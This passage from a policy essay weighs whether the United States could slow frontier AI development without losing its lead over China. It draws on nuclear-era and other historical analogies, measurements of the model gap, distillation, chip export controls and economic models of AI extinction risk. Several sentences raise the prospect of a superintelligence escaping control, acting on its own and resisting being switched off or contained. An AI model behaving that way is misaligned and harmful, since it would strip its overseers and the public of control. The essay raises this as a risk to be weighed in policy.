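| 31 January 1950 | Truman announces his decision | |
| By 4 February 1950 | | Senior officials discuss how to advance their own programme |
| 26 February 1950 | | Government orders work on two designs |
| Spring 1951 | Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam find a workable design | |
| 1 November 1952 | "Mike" test: over 10 megatons, from an 80-ton apparatus | |
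| 12 August 1953 | | Test of a 0.4-megaton bomb that an aircraft can carry |
| 1 March 1954 | "Bravo" test | |
| Early 1954 | | Scientists find a design similar to Teller and Ulam's |
| 22 November 1955 | | Test of that design: 1.6 megatons |

Holloway writes that American officials knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the test of August 1953. Russian archives have since revealed much of its history. The programme started small after Soviet spies sent reports of American research in 1945, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. Goncharov (1996), in *Thermonuclear Milestones 3 The Race Accelerates*, found that a Soviet committee considered the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's 1950 announcement that the United States would continue work on one. Holloway concludes that this announcement and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 each made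 the Soviet effort more urgent.

American work therefore sped up the Soviet programme, but restraint would probably not have ended it. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014), the programme became a high priority after the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, before Truman had decided whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who led much of the design work and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin. He thought Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have exploited it either way.

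But the claim that the Soviets were ahead was wrong. In January 1950 neither country had a working design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow, had passed on early American ideas, and Soviet scientists worked on one of them for years before giving it up as hopeless in early 1954. The physicist Hans Bethe told the Commission in 1952 that anyone who relied on what Fuchs knew would have failed as the Americans had. Holloway thinks the archives largely support Bethe, although Fuchs had passed on more than he admitted.

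The United States could probably have waited safely. Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged the committee's advice basically correct, and the dates in the table support him. The Mike test came 33 months after Truman's announcement. If the United States had started only after the Soviet test of August 1953 and taken as long, it would have tested a true hydrogen bomb around May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union. In the meantime it would have had a large arsenal of atomic bombs. In November 1952 it tested an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953.

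This calculation assumes that American scientists would have found the crucial idea just as quickly after a late start, which they might not have. A president who had held back would also have faced furious critics in 1953. Wellerstein and Geist describe Teller's complaint that Oppenheimer and others had squandered a lead. Oppenheimer changed his mind once Teller's work in 1951 showed that the hydrogen bomb was feasible. By then, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, he thought the Soviets were bound to build one.

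In 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who was ahead in developing the hydrogen bomb. The American Mike test had produced a far bigger explosion, but its apparatus was much too heavy to be a weapon. The Soviet bomb was twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki and fitted in an aircraft. American experts dismissed it as an enhanced atomic bomb, while Wellerstein and Geist argue that Soviet designers rightly saw it as a useful weapon and a step towards the next one. Bauschard asks which AI capability a country is supposed to lead in, and the same question was just as hard to answer about bombs in 1953. Within about three years of the Mike test both countries had true hydrogen bombs, and neither could dominate the other.

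### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, then used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of these missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such predictions by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the predicted Soviet lead, known as the "missile gap", an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

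The missile gap was in America's favour. After satellites had photographed Soviet launch sites, an intelligence estimate of September 1961 put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, and later accounts put the number ready for use at about four. Kennedy's administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and historians usually count his weakness in long-range missiles among the reasons. The United States had built up its missiles against a threat that did not exist, and this made its rival more willing to take risks.

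Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in AI. They compare the technology companies that warn about China with earlier groups that had special access to information, stood to gain from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats. But the United States has also underestimated a rival. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb earlier than most officials expected. Mistakes in both directions are a reason to gather better intelligence before making a large commitment.

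### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable in battle and added little for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from further American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

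In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections, and then expanded its own programme. Its military laboratories worked with Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement that the United States was ending its biological weapons programme. They assumed that the Americans had only hidden it better.

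In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. For almost two decades a major power had cheated on a treaty banning such weapons, which is strong evidence against relying on an AI agreement that nobody can check.

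The cheating gained the Soviet Union very little. It learned to produce anthrax and smallpox in huge quantities, which could have killed a great many people in a war. But it could not use a secret arsenal to deter or threaten anyone, and the arsenal did nothing to prevent the country's collapse. The United States kept its nuclear deterrent throughout and lost no important contest because it had given up biological weapons.

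Restraint that a rival did not match did little harm in the biological case because biological weapons were not decisive. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence, a Chinese project that secretly broke an agreement might also gain China less than it hoped, though it would still endanger everyone if the system escaped control. If Aschenbrenner is right, a single successful violation could be decisive, and the biological case would be no reason to think unmatched restraint is safe.

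### The supersonic airliner

The best historical test of the competitiveness argument is the race to build an airliner that could fly faster than sound. In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the US government to helping develop one. Britain and France were already developing Concorde together, and the Soviet Union was developing the Tupolev Tu-144. Supporters warned that without an American rival, the country would lose its leadership in aviation, thousands of jobs and much export income. Officials forecast that manufacturers might sell about 500 of the American planes, and airlines had reserved more than 100 of Boeing's design.

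Opponents of the supersonic airliner objected to its cost, its sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Nixon wanted to continue the program, but Congress ended the funding in March 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion. Boeing, already in a slump, laid off thousands of workers.

America's rivals kept developing supersonic airliners but gained little from them. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in 1973, fuel prices soared later that year, and the United States banned supersonic civilian flights over land. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines. The two governments spent more than £1 billion and recovered little of it. British Airways eventually made money from its Concorde flights, but only after taxpayers had paid to develop the aircraft. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less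 than a year. Boeing sold more than 1,500 of its slower but much larger 747s.

Congress had given up the most advanced airliner, but the country kept its aircraft industry. Supporters of the project had assumed that the fastest aircraft would win the market, but most passengers wanted cheap tickets. The most capable AI model could also fail to win its market if customers prefer a cheap, adequate one. However, Concorde is only one example, and its engineers could not make supersonic flight cheap, while AI developers have repeatedly cut their prices. Concorde's defenders also credit it with teaching European companies to work together, which later helped Airbus become Boeing's main competitor.

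### How superintelligence differs

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop much of it, and that it is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it does not hold, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

One way superintelligence differs from the hydrogen bomb is in its commercial value. Oppenheimer's committee could recommend restraint knowing that the bomb had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications", whereas people hope that superintelligence would cure diseases and make them rich. No part of the economy depends on superintelligence yet, so AI Frontiers argues that a ban would disrupt little. But companies already sell the frontier models from which they hope to build it, and limits on those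 models could cost them income now.

Truman could also decide the matter by giving orders to a government agency, whereas today the decision begins with companies and their investors. AI Frontiers estimates that the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. Private investors have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion for Stargate, a single programme of data centres. A president who wanted restraint would have to stop companies from doing what they already intend to do. If the president did nothing, there would still be something close to a race, with or without the new Manhattan Project that the congressional commission proposed in 2024.

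The Soviet Union saved time by stealing the design of an atomic bomb, but it still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole a trained AI model could run it at once on suitable computers, so a lead in software is easier to lose than a lead in bombs. Cheating on an AI agreement may also be harder to detect. Fermi and Rabi could count on a hydrogen bomb test being detected, but finishing a new model causes no explosion or fallout, so the means of checking compliance matter a great deal.

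Superintelligence differs most from past weapons in the danger it poses to the country that builds it. AI Frontiers points out that a nuclear weapon needs people to operate it, while superintelligence could act on its own. A country that built superintelligence might be unable to switch it off, whereas it could leave nuclear weapons unused. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is a partial precedent, since a secret weapons programme killed the country's own citizens, but anthrax could not plan or resist efforts to contain it. Rendall and colleagues think decades without nuclear war have made governments complacent, and that early success in controlling AI could do the same.

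## How large the American lead is, and what slowing would cost it

During the missile gap, the United States thought it was behind when it was well ahead, because it could not see what the Soviet Union had built. AI is easier to observe in one respect, since companies sell or give away most of their models and anyone can run the same tests on Chinese and American ones. Most estimates from these tests put the American lead between four and ten months. That is a wide range for a government deciding whether it can safely give up three months of its lead.

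### How researchers measure the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The average is more reliable than any single measurement. For example, Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, scored 145.3, just below the 146.8 scored by a model OpenAI had released five months earlier. The margin of error on the Alibaba score runs from 139.8 to 153.2, so its true score could be lower than that of an OpenAI model from January 2025 or higher than that of one from December 2025.

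The American government does its own testing through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2025, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was the best Chinese model so far but behind the leading American ones. The following spring, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

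CAISI uses a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times as high.

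### Why the estimates differ

Chinese models do better on public tests than on private ones. In DeepSeek's own published results, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed in advance to a set of tests, some of which developers could not have trained on. V4 scored 74 percent on a well-known public test of software repair, close to the 79 percent of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On CAISI's unpublished software test, it scored 44 percent, against 60 percent for Opus. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the same pattern across Chinese models, which were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese companies may be unintentionally tailoring their models to the public tests.

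Easy tests also make the gap look smaller than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging all models by one fixed set of tests, because each test suits the models of its time. Once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly, a weaker model can match their scores without matching their ability. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 was three points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but 33 points behind on abstract reasoning. This is a reason for caution about the figure in The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, which Bloomberg Intelligence produced in June 2026. The figure is a difference in scores, and nobody can convert it into months without knowing how fast the scores were rising.

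Several of the 2026 estimates cover only hacking and computer security. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found the best Chinese open-weight models trailing by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In July Moonshot claimed that its new model, Kimi K3, was comparable to the best American models. A joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* appears to repeat that figure as a gap in general intelligence, which Barry did not measure.

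Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the two since January 2026. Such figures don't measure the gap between China and the United States, though people sometimes quote them that way because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, because companies release models every few months and each release changes it. When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), though the article noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models on the way. Tom's Hardware later reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on one widely used index and the best Chinese model scored 47. It said the gap might grow to nine months.

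scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that all these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A government considering slowing down needs a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier.

They also leave out models that nobody outside the company can test. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models for internal use for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, based on its author's personal estimate. Private tests and unreleased models both suggest that the usual figure of six or seven months is too low. A lead of eight or nine months is more likely, though it could be shorter in some fields.

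### Where the lead comes from

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to explain what causes the gap. ChinaTalk summarises its reasoning, which has three steps.

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.

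3. Distillation gives China back about 6.5 of those months. IFP bases this figure on what little evidence there is, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

The remainder is 6.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch observes. This match supports the estimate but does not confirm it, because a smaller compute advantage and a smaller gain from distillation would leave the same remainder. There is some evidence that the compute advantage is smaller. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States had 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14 percent, a ratio of about five. This is lower than IFP's ratio, but the two are not directly comparable, because IFP compares leading companies and the Federal Reserve compares countries. If the lower ratio is the relevant one, compute alone would explain most of the observed gap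 and distillation would matter much less.

Distillation lets a follower avoid some of the computing that American companies need to improve their models, because the follower can train on those models' finished answers. American companies have no better models to copy, so they rely largely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and training strengthens whatever worked. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that reinforcement learning now takes more than half of American firms' computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Since DeepSeek was copying its own model, the experiment shows that distillation can work but does not measure how much China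 gains from American models.

The copying has grown quickly. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had caught three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months. CNAS (2026) explains that a developer copying a model this way can choose its questions to target particular skills.

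Analysts disagree about how much distillation contributes. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without it, which agrees with IFP. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers the effect oversold and doubts that losing access would slow Chinese companies much. Kyle Chan, testifying to a House committee, also thought distillation could not fully explain China's progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation helps a great deal with skills a company has not yet learned to train for itself and much less with other skills, so both sides can find supporting examples.

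The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's steady lag suggests copying, because independent invention would be less regular. But a steady ratio of American to Chinese compute would also produce a steady lag. The size of the distillation effect is the weakest number in IFP's estimate, and much of what follows depends on it.

### Other ways to follow

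A company a few months behind the leaders can copy them without distilling their models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers change jobs, gossip, and reconstruct methods from what the leaders make public. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade other companies to work on it. Epoch doubts that this copying makes up for having a tenth of the compute, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and also learn from their rivals.

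Training material also gets cheaper with time. American companies pay high prices for new specialist data and for the simulated tasks that models practise on. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later for far less, so a company willing to wait could spend the savings on something else. Stealing methods or a finished model would save even more. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that China's total gain from following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months, and that without that gain China would be 13 or 14 months behind.

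Chips are the hardest thing for China to copy. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have also barred sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. Even so, 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

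Chinese companies get these chips in several ways. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the export limits. Smugglers moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of top chips by relabelling them with an invented brand. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, American officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled chips. The White House has also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

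Renting has been the largest channel, because American rules long let Chinese companies use chips abroad that they could not buy. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

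Enforcement seems to work when governments try it. Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict its chip supply, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent. The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting. Tom's Hardware cites reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity and that Zhipu has postponed releases for lack of chips.

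### What a cut in compute would cost

IFP's figures allow a rough calculation of what slowing down would cost. Assume that the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so that each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is 3.25 months a doubling:

lead from compute = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute).

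80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is two doublings, which the formula converts to 6.5 months, the same as IFP's estimate. If the lead were directly proportional to the ratio, twice as many chips would have been enough to halve it. The logarithm therefore fits these numbers, although it remains an assumption about how the estimate works.

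| American compute | Ratio to China's | Lead from compute alone | Lead if China still recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut by 10 percent | 14.4 | 12.5 months | 6 months |
| Halved | 8 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
| Cut by three-quarters | 4 | 6.5 months | None |

Halving American compute would cut the current lead in half, and that lead is already shorter than 13 months because China is copying. Without the copying, the lead would be 13 months, and the same cut would shorten it by a quarter. If American companies could stop the copying first, they could halve their compute and still be further ahead than they are today.

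Because the formula is logarithmic, halving American compute shortens the lead by 3.25 months whether the starting ratio is 16 or the Federal Reserve's five. The result depends more on how many months of lead each doubling adds. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the top of that range, halving American compute would eliminate a seven-month lead.

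The calculation also covers only a one-time cut. A rule that froze American compute while China's kept growing would shorten the American lead by another 3.25 months each time China doubled its supply. A president who chose such a rule would therefore need to know how fast China can obtain chips, as well as how many it has.

Most safety laws under discussion would have a far smaller effect than this. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the disclosure and testing rules in California's and New York's laws add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and that outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1 percent. By the formula above, losing 2 percent of American compute would shorten the lead by about three days. The claim that every safety rule would make the United States lose the race to China is not credible, and the choice is difficult only for limits large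 enough to slow frontier development.

### Limits on inputs and delayed releases

ChinaTalk examines two such limits. In the first, the government restricts what companies may use, for example by capping compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. In the second, companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. This does not count as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before.

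ChinaTalk concludes that limits on inputs would erase a substantial part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each step in capability requires several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute sets a country back less than people expect. China is also short of chips and would have fewer advances to copy. In the table, the 6.5 months that China recovers would shrink as the American frontier slowed, so halving compute would leave the United States with a lead of more than 3.25 months.

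Some support for this comes from China. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden his AI researchers to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he thinks copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would make overtaking hard. A country that has relied on copying may slow down when there is less to copy, but it could also learn to do the original work. Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may come to regret cutting China off for that reason.

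Delayed releases would probably preserve the real lead and might widen it. ChinaTalk supposes that China gains six months by following the United States. If American companies held their models for six months longer, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries might hardly change. But if the best American models on sale are now seven months ahead, a six-month delay would at first reduce that visible lead to about one month. Customers would notice, although ChinaTalk does not expect Chinese companies to gain all the revenue that American companies lost.

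A longer delay would also give spies six more months to steal each AI model before anyone outside the company could use it. Outsiders would know less about what companies were running internally, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that nobody knows what form pacing would take, that estimates of the distillation effect vary considerably, and that how slowing would change the American lead depends on how fast AI is progressing when the slowdown begins. It also depends on whether American companies stop the copying by other means. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences last, the American lead should grow, but delaying releases would then set China back little further, so advocates of slowing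 cannot also credit delay with the months gained by the defences.

### Agentic coding, faster research and chip sales

An average lead of seven months would be little comfort if the lead were smaller in the work that matters most. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest in agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software by itself. AI research consists mostly of such work. In the copying that Anthropic reported in February, about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges came from one company, MiniMax, whose campaign focused on agentic coding.

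This skill is also hard to protect. American companies can hide a model's reasoning, but the customer's own computer usually runs the commands, so the customer sees every action the model takes. A Chinese company can record those actions, run the program to check whether they worked, and train on the successful ones. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. CAISI's private test suggests that DeepSeek V4 was further behind at programming than its public scores implied, but V4 is older than either of those models. A government planning to give up part of its lead should measure the gap in coding separately.

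Automated research could also make each month more valuable. If AI made research ten times faster, the 3.25 months lost by halving compute would be worth almost three years of progress at today's speed. IFP based its estimate on a period when people did most of the research, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of halving compute once research is automated. Anthropic considers the prospect of automated research a reason for urgency and argues that closing the loopholes on chips and distillation now could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would profit from those policies, but the lower end of its range is close to what IFP's figures imply if distillation stopped, so the claim is not far-fetched.

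The same possibility can support a slowdown. If research is about to accelerate, the months just before it does are the last in which safety researchers can keep up, and China's shortage of compute would limit how many automated researchers it could run. The United States could not safely ban automated research at home, let China develop it, and assume that an advantage in compute was still worth as many months of lead as before.

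Chip sales could affect the lead more than any of this. Astral Codex Ten reports that IFP projects the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. The ratio falls to 10 with smuggling at its usual rate, and to about two if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips. The formula converts these ratios into leads of about 16, 11 and 3 months, before accounting for distillation. The ratios cover only new compute, so the lead would approach those values only if the pattern continued for years. Over that time, unrestricted sales of advanced chips would shorten the American lead more than cutting American compute by three-quarters.

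Washington has both loosened and tightened its export controls. It allowed the H200 sales, although Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying to protect its own chip industry, and it has since tightened the rules on renting chips. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, argued that "every month counts" against China while pushing to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. If every month counts, export controls would gain time at less risk than neglecting safety, and relaxing them would leave an administration less room to slow down later.

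### How large a lead is enough

Anyone who wants to build a lead and then use it to slow down has to decide when the lead is large enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, put this question to people in Washington who wanted stricter export controls so that the United States could feel comfortable slowing down. None of them had a clear answer. Amodei himself writes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", which doesn't specify when to start slowing down.

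Qian thinks the obstacle is largely psychological. Capability tests have consistently placed China months behind, yet Americans keep finding other reasons to fear that it is about to win, such as its engineers, its electricity, its data, or how widely its industries use AI. Some of these comparisons will always favour China, so no test result can end the fear.

She also finds many of the fears poorly informed. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the chips and memory that China lacks. China's surveillance data is of little use in the later stages of training, which have produced most recent progress, and only about 1.1 percent of text on the web is in Chinese.

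Her argument does not prove that a seven-month lead is enough. Aschenbrenner, unlike the people Qian questioned, said how long a lead he wanted. He wanted two years, and someone who shares his expectations could reasonably find seven months too short.

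## What slowing would cost the economy, and what competitiveness rests on

A slowdown could be expensive even if the United States stayed ahead of China. It would delay the higher incomes and cures for diseases that people hope better AI will bring, and the profits that companies expect from it. Economists have used models to weigh such losses against the risk of a catastrophe. The results depend heavily on how much an extra dollar is worth to somebody who is already rich, and on whether AI would also help people live longer.

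### How much risk growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a technology that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, five times the American rate of the past 150 years, but might kill everyone. If people use it for *T* years, their consumption multiplies by e^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δ*T*), where δ is the yearly risk. They should keep using it until

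*v* = *g* / δ,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today, because they value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, *g*/δ is 10, so people should continue until they are rich enough for *v* to reach 10. If the risk is 2 percent, *g*/δ is only 5, and they should never start.

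How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on risk aversion, written γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, so wellbeing can rise without limit. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as income grows. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best choices are as follows.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
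|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up", but the table still shows how much the results depend on γ, which economists usually set at 1 or higher.

In a second model, people take the risk only once, when they adopt the technology, and then enjoy faster growth permanently. With γ at 2 and Jones's other assumptions, the value of the future is

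7 / *r* − 1 / (*r* + *g*),

where *r* is the rate at which the calculation discounts the future, including the yearly chance of dying. The 7 is the most a year of life can be worth however rich people become, and the second term is what they lose by not being infinitely rich yet. Without AI, *r* and *g* are both 2 percent, and the formula gives 325. Growth of 10 percent raises the result to about 342, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 325/342, or about 5 percent. Even infinite wealth would raise the result only to 350.

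Longer lives change the answer much more, because people who are already very rich gain little from extra money but still want extra years of life. Suppose AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. Then *r* falls to 1.5 percent, the result rises to 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent.

| γ | Acceptable risk for 10% growth | For infinite wealth at once | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
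|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column is the best economic argument for hurrying, but it depends on a very large medical gain. In the model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower all these limits.

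Jones's model also compares using AI now with never using it, but a government could wait and make it safer first. A blog post that extends the paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option of a pause, and in its corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases. Jones's formula can show how much a pause would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. With γ at 2 and a one-time risk of 4 percent, safety work during a one-year pause would have to cut the risk to about 3.9 percent if AI brings only growth, or to about 3.4 percent if AI would also halve the death rate.

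So someone who would accept a 29 percent risk rather than never have the technology should still wait a year if that would reduce the risk by little more than half a percentage point. This calculation assumes nobody else builds the technology in the meantime. If China would build it anyway, an American delay would reduce the risk by less.

### What a year's delay costs in dollars

American government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, meaning they would spend that much to prevent one death among many people who each face a small risk. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). People would pay more than a year of American output per person, about $85,000, because they would be protecting the rest of their lives, perhaps another 40 years.

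To compare this with the cost of a delay, we need a forecast of how much AI will add to growth. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a forecast that AI and other automation will add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year to US growth up to 2040. Losing one year of that growth would leave output permanently lower than it would have been. In the table below, we assume that the loss lasts 40 years and grows by 2 percent a year with the rest of the economy, and we discount later years at 4 percent a year.

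| AI's addition to yearly growth | Loss per person in the first year | Loss per person over 40 years | Cut in the risk of death that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | $510 | $14,000 | 0.14 points |
| 1.8 points | $1,530 | $42,000 | 0.42 points |
| 3.6 points | $3,060 | $84,000 | 0.84 points |

Even if growth reached the top of the forecast, a one-year delay that removed a 1 percent risk of death would be worth its cost. But if researchers learned nothing useful in that year, people would lose the growth and face nearly the same danger afterwards.

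The table probably overstates the cost of slowing only the frontier, because firms could keep finding uses for existing models. But the forecast does not assume superintelligence. If superintelligence would make the economy grow much faster than 3.6 points a year, a delay would cost more, though Jones's first paper suggests that people would value extra wealth less as they became richer.

None of this gives any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

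In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 percent chance that AI causes extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which still leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. When he varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of output.

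He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of output in response to a death rate of about 0.3 percent. The comparison shows that people will accept large economic losses to avoid a risk of death, though he acknowledges it doesn't show that they chose the right amount.

In a third of the simulations, it is best to spend nothing, either because the risk is very small or because money does little to reduce it. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main case, no spending would be worthwhile. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right figure was.

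One percent of American output is almost $300 billion a year, and current spending is tiny by comparison. Astral Codex Ten puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, at about $5 million and $15 million. It supposes that similar tests might cost OpenAI $25 million, at most a thousandth of the blog's estimate of the cost of training GPT-6.

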